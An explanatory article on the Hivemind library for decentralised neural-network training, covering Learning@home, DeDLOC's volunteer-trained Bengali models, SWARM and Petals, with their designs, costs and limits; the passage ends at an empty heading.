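# Hivemind's mission to open large-model training to under-resourced researchers

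## What did Hivemind set out to change, and why did it expect pooled hardware to work?

Hivemind is an open-source library for training neural networks on many computers connected over the internet. It works with PyTorch, a widely used framework for building such networks. Its developers made it for people who have no computing cluster but could borrow time on many ordinary machines. PyPI's *hivemind* page (2026), in the public index of Python software, describes the project as "Built to train models on thousands of volunteers across the world."

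Max Ryabinin, a researcher at the Russian technology company Yandex and at HSE University, began the project with Anton Gusev, who listed himself as independent. They set out the idea in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020).

Four names recur in the project's history. Learning@home is both the training system in that 2020 paper and the team that maintains the code. Hivemind is the library that grew out of the system. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeDLOC, a method for volunteers to train one model together. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of the same name that lets people run and adapt very large models that others have trained. DeDLOC and Petals both run on Hivemind, and researchers from Yandex, HSE University and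 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, worked on both. The library's software record, *Hivemind* (Ryabinin, Borzunov and colleagues), lists ten authors, including Gusev and Diskin.

### Why large models need fast links

A neural network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, and computes a gradient, which is the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce that error. It applies the changes and repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this arithmetic quickly, but their memory is limited. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 GB at two bytes each. The home PCs that Ryabinin and Gusev had in mind had GPUs with 2 to 12 GB of memory.

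Several machines therefore have to share the work, and the usual ways of sharing it create heavy network traffic. In data-parallel training, every machine holds the whole model, processes different examples and shares its gradients with the others. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues calculate that a model of one billion parameters, small by the standards of GPT-3, produces 2 GB of gradients for each exchange. Sending 2 GB takes 160 seconds over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. It takes 0.04 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, the network speed Microsoft announced for each GPU server in the supercomputer it built for OpenAI.

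Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers across several machines, so no single machine has to hold the whole model. Each machine passes its results to the one holding the next layers. If one machine drops out, training stops for everybody. Each link in the chain also adds a delay, which Ryabinin and Gusev assume is 20 to 250 milliseconds per message on home connections.

Volunteer computing, in which people donate time on their own machines to a large calculation, had avoided these problems by choosing calculations that need almost no communication. Folding@home, founded in 2000 to study how proteins fold, is the best-known case. Its researchers cut long simulations into small "work units" that run "completely independently of one another", as *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* explains. A volunteer's computer fetches a unit, works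 on it at its own pace, and sends back the result. If the owner switches the machine off, the project loses only that unit.

Training a single network is harder to divide because each step depends on the parameters produced by the previous one. Earlier attempts to use volunteers in machine learning had mostly worked around this problem. Ryabinin and Gusev describe one project that trained many candidate networks, each on a single device. In another, Leela Chess Zero, volunteers generated chess games while a central server did all the training. A third project trained one shared model, but the model had to fit on a single consumer GPU, and every participant had to communicate with the same central server.

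### The mission

Hivemind arose from a complaint that hardware prices had begun to limit who could do research. Ryabinin and Gusev predicted that if models kept growing on ever larger clusters, competitive work would end up with labs that have "massive budgets". Their stated aim was to let researchers "train models on the scale currently available only to large corporations". The project made the same case to a general audience on its website, warning that if the future of AI is to be bright, "it can't be private". *Learning home hivemind*, a blog post, reproduced the site's text in September 2020.

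Diskin and colleagues also argued that, although companies and universities publish trained models for others to reuse, the selection follows the interests of whoever paid for the training. They wrote that up-to-date language models were hard to find for more than a handful of languages, and that public collections of vision models rarely covered satellite images or microscopy. Researchers in those areas end up working on whatever the available models allow "rather than the problems that most need solving". *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2021) advertised a public training run to individual researchers and small labs with the slogan "Yes we can!"

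The mission depends on four claims, and any one of them could fail while the others held:

1. Home computers together hold enough raw computing power to train the largest models.
2. Slow and unreliable internet links need not waste that power.
3. Enough volunteers will come.
4. The people who gain will be those whom the cost of hardware otherwise shuts out.

### Is the computing power there?

Ryabinin and Gusev write at the start of their paper that the cluster used to train GPT-3 cost over $250 million, and that the raw power of a hundred thousand $2,500 desktops "dwarfs" that of such a machine. Those desktops would also cost $250 million in total, so pooling does not make the hardware cheaper to buy. It saves the researcher money because the owners have already bought their computers for their own purposes and would keep paying for the electricity.

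The $250 million is Ryabinin and Gusev's own estimate, based on a Microsoft announcement that lists 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores but no price. It is also the cost of buying a whole cluster, which can train many models. For a single GPT-3 training run, they cite estimates of $4.6 million to $12 million, or roughly two to five per cent of the purchase price. Few university groups could afford that either, but it is a better measure of the funding a lab lacks when it wants to train one such model.

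In theory, the desktops do have more computing power. In an appendix, Ryabinin and Gusev put the GPUs in such PCs at 50 to 80% of the speed of a V100, a data-centre GPU of the period, and estimate that 10,000 desktops have 8 to 15 times the throughput of 512 V100s. Those numbers fit an earlier *Learning@home* draft, Riabinin (2020, the same author under another spelling), which compared ten thousand desktops with a $25 million cluster, also at equal cost. At the same ratios, the 100,000 desktops in the later comparison would equal 50,000 to 80,000 V100s, or five to eight times Microsoft's 10,000 GPUs, if those were V100s and every desktop ran all day. Ryabinin and Gusev expect most volunteers to be available only part-time, and 5 to 20% of machines to fail at least once a day.

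The first claim looks sound, even allowing generously for volunteers being offline, because volunteers had already assembled pools of this size. Folding@home reported 146,091 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) in January 2019, close to the 148,600 reported for Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer that November. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 700,000 people contributed to Folding@home, according to Diskin and colleagues. It was less clear whether a neural network could be trained on such a pool.

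### How the first design worked

Learning@home changed the neural network's design to suit the connections between computers. It uses a mixture-of-experts layer, made of many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process any given input. Researchers had used such layers inside clusters for years, but Ryabinin and Gusev spread the experts over the internet. Each participating computer, or peer, hosts as many experts as its GPU can hold, so a model can grow far beyond the memory of any one peer.

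The layer first has to choose experts for each input. A small component called the gating function does this by giving every expert a score, which becomes unworkable if there are millions of them. The authors therefore place the experts on a grid with d dimensions and M positions along each, so that an expert f has coordinates (u₀, u₁, …) like a seat in a theatre. For an input x, the gating function computes one list of M scores per dimension, and an expert's total is the sum of the scores at its coordinates:

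g(x, f) = g₀(x)[u₀] + g₁(x)[u₁] + … + g_{d−1}(x)[u_{d−1}]

A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million places, yet the gating function produces only 2,048 numbers to cover them all.

Many places on the grid are empty, and others become empty as people switch off their machines. Peers find out which experts exist and where they are through a distributed hash table (DHT), a lookup table spread over many computers, with no central server. BitTorrent file sharing uses the same kind of table. Each peer stores a small part of it and the addresses of a few other peers, and a query passes from peer to peer until it reaches the right entry. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of peers, so a much larger network adds only a few.

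The search then goes one dimension at a time. Suppose the experts are named "ffn.2.1", "ffn.2.6" and "ffn.3.5". The peer takes the best-scoring first coordinates, say 2 and 3, and looks up "ffn.2.\*" and "ffn.3.\*" in the DHT, which returns the second coordinates of live experts. It adds the scores for those coordinates, keeps the best k experts (four, in the experiments), looks up their addresses and sends them the input. Peers regularly re-announce their experts with a time stamp, so stale entries drop out of the search.

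When the outputs come back, the peer averages them, weighting each expert in proportion to exp(g(x, f)), so that higher-scoring experts count for more. If an expert has crashed or takes too long, the peer leaves it out and rescales the other weights to add up to one. Networks often train well with dropout, a standard technique that switches off parts of them at random, and the authors expected missing experts to have much the same effect. Over time, the experts should come to overlap in what they can do, which makes losing any one of them less harmful. Peers also save recent copies of their experts' parameters in the DHT, so that a newcomer can take over from a peer that has left.

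In the backward pass, the peer sends gradients to the same experts, and each expert updates its parameters immediately, without waiting for the rest of the network. Meanwhile the peer has other batches in progress, up to hundreds of them, so its GPU does not sit idle while messages cross the internet. The known drawback of this asynchronous training is that by the time a gradient arrives, other batches may have changed the parameters it was computed for. Such "stale" gradients can slow learning or spoil it. This is less of a problem for a mixture-of-experts than for an ordinary network, because two inputs will usually pass through different experts and so don't change each other's parameters.

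### What the 2020 tests covered

Ryabinin and Gusev first measured speed by spreading a model of 224 identical blocks over four GTX 1080 consumer GPUs and adding a random delay after each block. With delays approaching 200 milliseconds, Learning@home kept nearly all of its throughput, while conventional model-parallel training, which passes each batch from one machine to the next, slowed sharply.

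Ryabinin and Gusev repeated the comparison over real distances with three rented cloud machines, each with one K80 GPU, in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe. The average delay was 92 milliseconds. With simple feed-forward blocks, they report 300.8 samples per second for Learning@home and 7.23 for the conventional method. With Transformer blocks, which language models use, the figures were 0.68 and 0.01. Learning@home was therefore about 42 and 68 times as fast, but at 0.68 samples per second, a million samples would take 17 days. Tolerance of delay does not explain the whole gap. In the referees' reports published by NeurIPS (2020), the conference that accepted the paper, one referee asked why Learning@home was faster even with no network delay. Keeping many batches in progress at once probably accounts for part of the advantage.

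The authors next tested whether a network would still learn despite delays and failures. On MNIST, an easy, standard set of handwritten digits, they compared an ordinary network with three mixtures of experts of different sizes. Delays averaged a tenth of a second in one setting and one second in another, and in a further run each expert failed to respond to 10% of requests. Longer delays hurt every model, but they hurt the mixtures much less, and the largest mixture least. The authors then trained a version of Transformer-XL, a language model, with 256 experts across 16 layers on a small text collection called WikiText-2, with one-second delays and 10% of requests failing. It was similarly resilient, and the failures slightly improved the result. The authors attributed this improvement to the dropout effect, which keeps a model from memorising a small dataset, so the improvement may not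 carry over to the huge datasets that large models need.

In the last test, the DHT took 317 milliseconds to find the four best experts with 100 nodes, 528 with 1,000 and 764 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in nodes added a little over 200 milliseconds, as expected of a logarithmic search. The paper's conclusion that Learning@home "can scale to thousands of nodes" rests on this test alone, which covers only the lookup, while the throughput tests used three or four GPUs.

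The referees noticed that no volunteers took part in any of this. One wrote that the paper read "more as a proposal document". Another doubted the assumption that homes have 100 megabits per second in both directions, and declined to raise the paper's score because nobody can know how a peer-to-peer system performs before people deploy it. The Transformer-XL experiment was added after the first round of reviews. A third referee then raised the score, partly because of the experiment but mainly because "this direction needs some support and encouragement".

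The doubt about bandwidth was reasonable. Ryabinin and Gusev reported that their throughput tests used 100 to 200 megabits per second, about what a good home connection in a large city offered. Three years later, Ryabinin and colleagues wrote that the same method needs at least 1 gigabit per second and supports only specific architectures. By its lead author's later account, the first design was too demanding for most of the homes it was meant to use. The second claim remained open, and DeDLOC and Petals each approached it differently. Learning@home's *Acknowledgements* credit students at the Yandex School of Data Analysis with helping to run the "first truly collaborative experiments".

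### Who would volunteer, and for whom?

The 2020 paper offers least on the third and fourth claims, but Ryabinin and Gusev discuss them frankly in its broader-impact statement. They warn that a project's appeal to volunteers will depend on its subject, current social trends and even the researcher's personality. They expect teaching software to play games, or fighting a pandemic, to attract more computers than "deep learning applied to soil science". They conclude that volunteer computing is biased towards exciting or socially relevant research, just as conventional supercomputing is biased towards the interests of its funders.

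This puts the two claims in tension. Folding@home's numbers show that some causes attract a great many volunteers, but those causes tend to have public attention already. A soil scientist without a cluster may be the kind of researcher the mission is meant to help and still find nobody willing to leave a computer running overnight.

Volunteers would also take on some risk. The authors note that attackers could secretly train models on hijacked machines, as criminals already did to mine cryptocurrency, and that heavy use could congest local networks. One faulty or malicious expert could damage the whole model by returning bad numbers, although a mixture limits the harm because few inputs pass through any one expert.

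Ryabinin and Gusev suggested arrangements that rely less on goodwill. Participants could earn use of the finished model in proportion to what they contributed, or a web service could accept computing time in place of advertising or a subscription. Several labs could also combine their existing hardware to train a larger model than any of them could alone. The soil scientist would then not need to recruit volunteers from the public, but would need other soil scientists with GPUs.

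## Can volunteers train a useful model together?

Bengali has more than 230 million native speakers, but in 2021 it had few trained language models. Diskin and colleagues designed DeDLOC so that communities poorly served by public model collections could train their own models on computers lent by volunteers. The earlier Learning@home system required a special kind of network whose parts were spread across the peers. In DeDLOC, each peer holds a complete copy of an ordinary network, as in other data-parallel training. The difficulty is letting fast and slow computers share gradients without delaying one another.

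### How DeDLOC shares out the work

Conventional data-parallel training gives every machine the same number of examples, so the faster machines wait for the slowest. DeDLOC fixes only the total number of examples the group processes per step, called the target batch size, which was 4,096 in the first Bengali run. Each peer accumulates gradients at its own pace, while a distributed hash table tracks the group's total. Once the group reaches the target, the peers average their gradients, weighted by how many examples each processed, and each applies the same update to its copy of the model. A peer that has missed a step downloads the current parameters from another peer and resumes training.

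Newcomers therefore make each batch fill faster without changing its size. Diskin and colleagues call the procedure mathematically equivalent to large-batch training on a cluster, which is strictly true only if peers wait for the averages before starting the next batch. Peers usually skip this wait to save time, so each gradient is one step out of date. The delay seems to have done little harm. In the Bengali run, the model's error at each step was almost exactly what it was on a conventional server.

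No single peer has to collect everybody's gradients. The peers divide the model's parameters among themselves, and each one receives its portion of the gradient from all the others, averages it and sends the result back. How often the group can take a step then depends on the slower of two rates:

computing rate = (s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ) / B

averaging rate = (g₁ᵢ + g₂ᵢ + … + gₙᵢ) / P, for the peer i with the smallest sum

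Here s is the number of examples a peer can process per second, c is 1 if the peer computes gradients and 0 otherwise, and B is the batch size. P is the number of parameters, and g₁ᵢ is the speed at which peer 1 returns averaged values to peer i.

If 20 GPUs each process 10 examples a second, they fill a batch of 4,096 in about 20 seconds. Averaging the gradients takes 34 seconds if the model has 17 million parameters and the worst-connected peer receives 500,000 averaged values a second, so the GPUs are faster than they need to be. With two fewer GPUs computing gradients, filling the batch would still take only 23 seconds. Averaging might become much faster, because an averaging peer can go no faster than the slowest computer sending it gradients, and a machine with a poor upload speed can therefore slow the whole group by contributing.

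Choosing which peers compute and which average is an optimisation problem, limited by each peer's upload and download speeds. Diskin and colleagues turn it into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, by maximising a new variable that cannot exceed either the computing rate or the averaging rate. They also let c take any value between 0 and 1, and a peer whose c is below 1 discards its gradients and helps only with averaging. Every peer solves the same program with the same settings, so they all reach the same plan without negotiating. Solving it takes under 50 milliseconds, and the peers do so about twice a minute as machines join and leave.

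This planning helps when the machines differ. On identical machines, DeDLOC was no faster at averaging than All-Reduce, the usual cluster method, in which every machine averages an equal share. On a mix of eight well-connected servers and sixteen slower workstations, DeDLOC was 1.9 times as fast.

A second controlled test used sixteen T4s, modest data-centre GPUs, to train a language model. Cutting their connections from 25 gigabits per second to between 50 and 200 megabits made training about 2.5 times slower. DeDLOC's planning recovered part of the loss, and four extra machines without GPUs, which only averaged gradients, recovered a little more. Adding eight GPUs that worked in eight-hour shifts brought training to 74% of its original speed. An average of 20 GPUs were running by then, so each delivered roughly 60% of what it would have on a fast network. Someone whose GPUs cost nothing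 could tolerate that loss, though it would be substantial for anyone paying by the hour.

Home computers also brought more mundane problems. Most sit behind routers that block incoming connections, so peers help each other open a direct path or relay the traffic through a third machine. A peer that still can't accept connections can send its gradients to other peers and let them do the averaging. Volunteers stream the training data, like online video, so they don't have to download the whole dataset first. At least one stable machine must always be online to admit new peers, but it can be a cheap server without a GPU.

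### Why the models were small

However well training is planned, volunteers must still send a gradient as large as the model. At 100 megabits per second, a 16-bit gradient for 17 million parameters takes about 2.7 seconds to send. For 176 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-3, it takes 7.8 hours. The first Bengali model trained for at least 10,000 steps, and sending gradients for that many steps at the larger size would take nearly nine years. Peers that average gradients must also send the results back, which can double the traffic.

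All three public runs used parameter sharing, in which several layers of a network use the same parameters. This leaves fewer parameters to store and send, but the amount of computing stays the same because each example still passes through every layer. That suits volunteers, who have more processing power than bandwidth. For the Bengali runs, Diskin and colleagues chose ALBERT, an existing language-model design that uses parameter sharing.

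Sharing parameters leaves a model with fewer distinct ones, so it has less room to store what it learns. Other ways to compensate for slow connections avoid this loss. Home connections run at about a thousandth of cluster speed, according to the web page of Training Transformers Together, the 2021 image-model run, which lists several of these methods. Larger batches let peers exchange gradients less often, and rounding the numbers in a gradient makes each exchange smaller. Peers can also send one set of gradients while computing the next.

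In September 2021 Ryabinin put DeDLOC's practical limit at about one billion parameters, according to BigDATAwire's *An All-Volunteer Deep Learning Army* (2021). He hoped to reach the size of GPT-3 eventually. Better compression has since raised the limit. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports an average of 70 seconds of communication for a 70-billion-parameter model, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second. Sending a full 16-bit gradient for a model of that size would take 2.8 hours at 110 megabits per second. However, the suggested equipment for each participant was eight B200s, which are expensive data-centre GPUs. *Agora* (2026) is closer to Hivemind's aim of opening training to under-resourced researchers. It reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, with each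 machine holding only one part of the model.

### Two models for Bengali

The first public test of DeDLOC began in May 2021. Diskin and colleagues recruited 30 Bengali speakers and 10 outside collaborators, largely through Neuropark, an online community. Before training began, Bengali speakers checked how the software split their language into sentences and pieces of words. The participants also chose the model's name, sahajBERT, in a poll.

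sahajBERT learned by filling in hidden words in Bengali Wikipedia and in a larger collection of web text. Such a model does not hold conversations. Researchers fine-tune it, meaning that they train it a little further on labelled examples, for tasks such as sorting articles by subject.

The 40 participants contributed time on 91 devices, usually with 15 to 35 active at once. Training took eight days and ran 1.8 times as fast as on a server with eight V100 GPUs. Ten people supplied 70% of the roughly 2,420 hours of running time listed on the leaderboard of the model's page, Neuropark's *sahajBERT*. Usernames matching five of the paper's authors account for about an eighth of the total hours.

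In September the organisers started training a larger model, sahajBERT-XL, with 72.5 million parameters compared with the original's 17 million. They started from a partly trained copy of the first model to save time, but still estimated that training would take more than three months on eight V100 GPUs. Fourteen volunteers finished it in 22 days, using both GPUs and TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. The two kinds of chip use different 16-bit number formats, and mixing the formats made training fail repeatedly until the organisers switched the TPUs to 32-bit numbers.

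Diskin and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on two Bengali tasks: finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, and sorting news articles by category. The strongest existing model in their comparison was XLM-R Large, which covers 100 languages and was trained on five hundred data-centre GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | Finding names (F1 score) | Sorting news (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
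| XLM-R Large | 560 million | 96.48 | 90.05 |
| sahajBERT | 17 million | 95.45 | 91.97 |
| sahajBERT-XL | 72.5 million | 96.59 | 92.91 |

With about a thirty-third of XLM-R's parameters, sahajBERT scored one point lower than XLM-R at recognizing names but nearly two points higher at classifying news articles. It also beat two models smaller than XLM-R that already covered Bengali, one of them by more than 17 points on news. sahajBERT-XL scored highest on both tasks, although its 0.11-point lead over XLM-R on names is smaller than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs.

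The Bengali models are good evidence for the mission. A community picked a language that large labs had served poorly, and within weeks it had a compact model that matched or beat the best other model in the comparison. The comparison covered only two tasks, though, and XLM-R had to divide its capacity among 100 languages.

### A harder test with images

The organisers tried a more ambitious project at the NeurIPS conference in December 2021, where they invited anyone watching to help train a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. They based it on DALL-E, which OpenAI had announced that year. The model had about 1.1 billion parameters, but sharing parameters cut the number of distinct ones roughly eightfold. Sending a 16-bit gradient for all 1.1 billion at 100 megabits per second would have taken almost three minutes. Sharing parameters and rounding most numbers to 8 bits reduced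 this to about 11 seconds.

According to *Training Transformers Together*, the training run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of its planned schedule. Besides the authors, 37 volunteers took part for at least ten minutes each. The finished model drew realistic pictures for some descriptions, but for others it got the colours, textures and style right and the shapes wrong. The paper attributes these errors to the model being too small to retain the full diversity of its training images. The model card mentions incomplete training and a lack of extensive experiments with the design, and recommends the model for research only. All of these may have contributed, and a single unfinished run can't separate their effects.

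The run also needed more bandwidth from its volunteers. According to the Training Transformers Together web page, one participant measured 50 GB uploaded and 50 GB downloaded every six hours. That averages under 20 megabits per second in each direction, which many homes could manage, but a machine left on for a month would move about 12,000 GB. The average device in the first Bengali run had used less than half as much, 6.95 GB an hour, which Diskin and colleagues compared to streaming high-quality video.

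### Whose computers were these?

The case for Hivemind rested on idle home computers, but most of the instructions directed volunteers to free cloud services. In the recruitment post for the first run, *Collaborative Training Experiment of an Albert Model for Bengali*, the organisers asked for a Google Colab account and added, "That's everything you need." Colab lets people run code from a web browser on Google's machines, including GPUs, free within limits. In the launch message, the organisers offered Colab and Kaggle, a similar service, and promised an option for people's own GPUs later. In the second call, *Collaborative Training Experiment Round 2 with Yandex and HuggingFace*, they asked for home GPUs with at least 6 GB of memory, but also asked volunteers to use free cloud GPUs and TPUs.

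In the first run, the organisers added sixteen rented T4s. If all sixteen had run for the full eight days, they would have supplied 3,072 GPU-hours, more than the 2,420 hours on the participants' leaderboard. In their cost analysis, Diskin and colleagues treat sixteen T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s. By that estimate, the organisers' machines alone could have matched the eight-V100 server, and the volunteers would have supplied the other 0.8 of the "1.8 times as fast" figure. The T4s' share may have been smaller, because the cloud company could reclaim them at any moment.

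This matters for the costs as well. The paper compares monthly prices for groups of machines with about the same training speed:

| Setup | Monthly cost to the organiser |
|---|---|
| 8 V100s, rented on demand | $16,898 |
| 8 V100s, which the provider may reclaim | $5,133 |
| 16 T4s, which the provider may reclaim | $2,074 |
| Volunteers' GPUs, plus four rented servers without GPUs | $257 |

The large gap between $16,898 and $257 comes from comparing the most expensive way of renting GPUs with a setup in which other people provide them all. Diskin and colleagues estimate that each of 16 volunteers would pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet access. With those bills included, the volunteer setup costs $400 to $740, or between a fifth and a little over a third of the price of the cheapest rented GPUs. The organiser also has to choose a cloud provider that doesn't charge for network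 traffic, because those charges could reach $5,000 to $6,000 a month.

The first Bengali run included the sixteen T4s, so it differed from the $257 setup. Using them for eight days cost about $550 at the listed price. The T4s alone would have taken about two weeks and cost roughly $1,000. By this rough estimate, the 40 volunteers saved the project six days and a little over $400.

sahajBERT-XL makes a better financial case. Three months of eight V100s would have cost about $15,400 at the reclaimable rate and $50,700 on demand, sums that could stop a small group from starting. Fourteen people avoided that bill, though largely because cloud companies were giving processor time away.

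Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Colab list "running distributed computing workers" among the activities forbidden to free users, and state that Google may end such sessions without notice. A newer edition, Google's *Frequently asked questions*, keeps extra restrictions on free sessions, describes free access to GPUs as "heavily restricted" and caps a session at 12 hours. Users can pay to lift the restrictions. Under these rules, a community that copied the Bengali approach would need members with suitable GPUs at home or money for cloud time, which the under-resourced groups in Hivemind's mission are least likely to have.

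### Who was allowed to join?

DeDLOC averages all participants' gradients into one model, so one participant can ruin it by sending absurdly large numbers, either maliciously or because of a broken GPU. For the Bengali run, Diskin and colleagues relied on an allowlist of approved participants.

A volunteer gave the organisers a Hugging Face username, and a moderator added it to a list of approved users. When the volunteer's computer tried to join, a central server checked the account and the list, then issued a temporary, digitally signed pass. Peers attached the pass to every message, along with the time, a random code and their own signature. The recipient could reject messages from strangers, messages altered in transit, and old messages resent by an eavesdropper.

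The list controlled who could send gradients, but not whether the gradients were good. If an approved participant sent bad ones, the moderators could remove that person and restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. The organisers also pointed to averaging methods that limit the influence of extreme values. One of these, published in 2021, can detect and ban cheating participants without a trusted machine.

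The allowlist let the organisers credit each person's work on the public leaderboard, but it also gave a supposedly decentralised project a central gatekeeper. Newcomers needed an account with a particular company and a moderator's approval, and nobody could join or renew an expired pass while the server was down. This was a small burden for 40 people who shared a chat group, but it would be a heavy one at the scale of the hundred thousand desktops in Ryabinin and Gusev's original comparison. *Covenant-72B* (2026) later did without an allowlist. Anyone could contribute to its 72-billion-parameter model, and an automated system checked the contributions and rewarded the contributors.

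## Can researchers use models too large for their own machines?

DeDLOC requires every peer to hold the whole model, so adding volunteers doesn't help if the model is too large for their GPUs. Hivemind's developers worked on two ways around this limit. SWARM parallelism, which Ryabinin and colleagues described in 2023, splits a model among unreliable peers so they can train it together. Petals starts from models that others have already trained.

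### Splitting a model to train it

SWARM is a form of pipeline parallelism that can keep running after losing a machine, because it assigns several peers to each group of layers. A peer that finishes its part of a batch can send the results to any peer holding the next group, so each batch takes its own route. If the chosen peer doesn't answer, the sender tries another with the same layers. When one group loses so many peers that it slows the others, peers move to it from groups that have more.

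Slow connections also become less of a bottleneck for pipelines as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers means that twice as many numbers represent each token, so peers have twice as much data to send but roughly four times as much arithmetic to do. The GPUs therefore spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

In their largest run, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model with about 1 billion distinct parameters, equivalent to 13 billion without parameter sharing. The 13 billion figure is about twelve times the size of the image model that volunteers had trained in 2021. The peers were rented machines with T4 GPUs and connections slower than 200 megabits per second, and the provider could reclaim them. The run therefore tested training with slow connections and sudden departures, but not whether volunteers would join.

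### Why one computer is too slow

By 2022 researchers could get a very large model without training it themselves. BigScience, an open research collaboration, had released BLOOM for anyone to download. The model has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Few people could run it, because it needs about 350 GB of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter.

Offloading avoids the memory problem by keeping the model in ordinary memory or on disk and loading it onto the GPU layer by layer. The trouble is that a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token has to pass through every layer. Even at one byte per parameter, the computer must move 176 GB to the GPU for each token. The fastest connection that Borzunov and colleagues considered carries 256 gigabits per second:

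176 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 256 gigabits per second = 5.5 seconds per token

That is 0.18 tokens per second, not counting time for the arithmetic. Loading from a solid-state disk takes at least 22 seconds per token.

Petals leaves the layers in place on many computers and sends each token from one computer to the next. BLOOM represents a token as 14,336 numbers, or about 29 KB at 16 bits each, which takes 2.3 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Petals rounds the numbers to 8 bits, which halves that time. For a model this large, sending a token across the internet can be quicker than loading layers from a computer's own memory.

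### How a token travels through Petals

When a user asks BLOOM to continue a sentence, the user's computer, called the client, holds only the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The embeddings make up about 2% of the model, and the client needs 12 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU. Other people's computers, called servers, hold BLOOM's 70 blocks of layers, with several consecutive blocks on each server.

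The client finds servers that together hold every block, measures the delay to each, and picks the chain it expects to be fastest. It converts the sentence's tokens to numbers using its table and sends them to the first server. That server runs its blocks and passes the resulting numbers, called hidden states, to the next. When the final hidden states return, the client computes a probability for every possible next token and chooses one. It then sends the new token through the same chain.

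To process a token, each layer needs information about the tokens before it. Servers keep this information in a cache, so the client doesn't have to send the whole text again at every step. The cache is lost if a server leaves, so the client keeps a copy of the inputs each server has received. When a server leaves, the client finds another one holding the same blocks and sends it the saved inputs, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache.

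In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested this recovery on a smaller version of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, using four GPUs in one machine and simulated failures. With texts of 1,024 tokens and no failures, Petals' method ran at 10.7 tokens per second, compared with 15.5 for a standard system that starts again after each failure. The developers attributed the gap to their less mature code. When one message in a thousand failed, Petals' method ran at 7.76 tokens per second and the standard system at 0.48. When one in a hundred failed, the standard system did not finish within an hour.

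Servers also have to choose which blocks to hold. Each server lists its blocks and speed in Hivemind's distributed hash table. A new server takes the consecutive blocks with the least capacity, because the block with the least capacity limits the speed of the whole model. Servers later switch blocks if they calculate that doing so would raise total speed by at least 20%. In a simulation with 206 servers joining and leaving, this kept throughput within 10 to 15% of the best possible most of the time. When servers chose blocks at random, the network usually had no complete copy of the model.

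### How many GPUs does BLOOM need?

Borzunov and colleagues designed Petals for servers with at least 8 GB of GPU memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the sum is:

176 billion × 2 bytes = 352 GB, and 352 ÷ 8 = 44 GPUs

Storing most of BLOOM's parameters in 8 bits halves the model's size to 176 GB and the number of GPUs needed to 22. It also halves the number of trips across the network and leaves fewer machines that could fail partway through. The change barely affects quality. BLOOM averaged 70.3% on three standard tests with 8-bit parameters and 70.1% with 16-bit ones.

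Twenty-two cards is a slight underestimate. A block takes up about 2.5 GB, so an 8 GB card holds three whole blocks, and 70 blocks need 24 cards. Each card then has only about 0.6 GB left for its users' caches. A public network would also benefit from several copies of every block, so that the chain doesn't break when one machine leaves.

### Adapting a model without changing it

Fine-tuning all of BLOOM's parameters for a new task would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory to store the model, gradients and optimizer states. It would also be impractical on shared servers, since one user's changes would alter the model for everyone else.

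Petals relies on parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the user trains a small set of added parameters while the model's original ones stay fixed. Prompt tuning, for example, places a few artificial "tokens" before the text, and the software adjusts their numerical values until the model does the task well. For BLOOM, sixteen of these tokens have about 229,000 parameters in total, roughly one for every 770,000 in the model.

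The client stores these parameters and sends each batch of examples through the chain of servers. It compares the final output with the correct answers, then sends gradients back through the chain. Each server works out how a change in its input would have affected the error and returns that information, which the client uses to adjust the added parameters. Because the servers don't update their own layers, many people can use them to train for different tasks at once. They can also publish their additions for others to use.

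Borzunov and colleagues measured 272.6 tokens per second forward through the chain and 82.8 backward, using three A100s, which are powerful data-centre GPUs, on a fast network. The test used sixteen added tokens and batches of 32 texts. At those speeds, one pass through 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each would take about five and a half hours, which is manageable for a small lab, although volunteers' machines would be slower.

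### Why researchers want the hidden states

A researcher who only wants BLOOM's answers could pay a company to run the model, then query it through an API, a service that other programs can call. Such services usually return text and perhaps some probabilities, but they rarely let the user see or change the model's intermediate calculations. A provider can also withdraw a model, as Borzunov and colleagues point out in a July 2023 blog post, and then nobody can repeat experiments that depended on it.

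Hidden states matter most to people who study how models work. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy hidden states from one run into another to see which ones change the answer. Petals has to send hidden states between computers anyway, so a client can read them, alter them or insert its own layers between the servers' blocks.

There is evidence that researchers lacked this kind of access. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 papers on the inner workings of models. About 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much stronger open models were available. The team attributes part of this gap to the cost and engineering work of running large models.

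Their own solution, NDIF, keeps large models on a shared cluster and lets researchers send their experiments to it. On the same GPU and network, Petals was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary use but much slower for activation patching, because a Petals user has to download the hidden states, change them and send them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the cluster. Petals gives researchers the access they need, but its design slows down the experiments that most depend on that access.

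### How fast was it?

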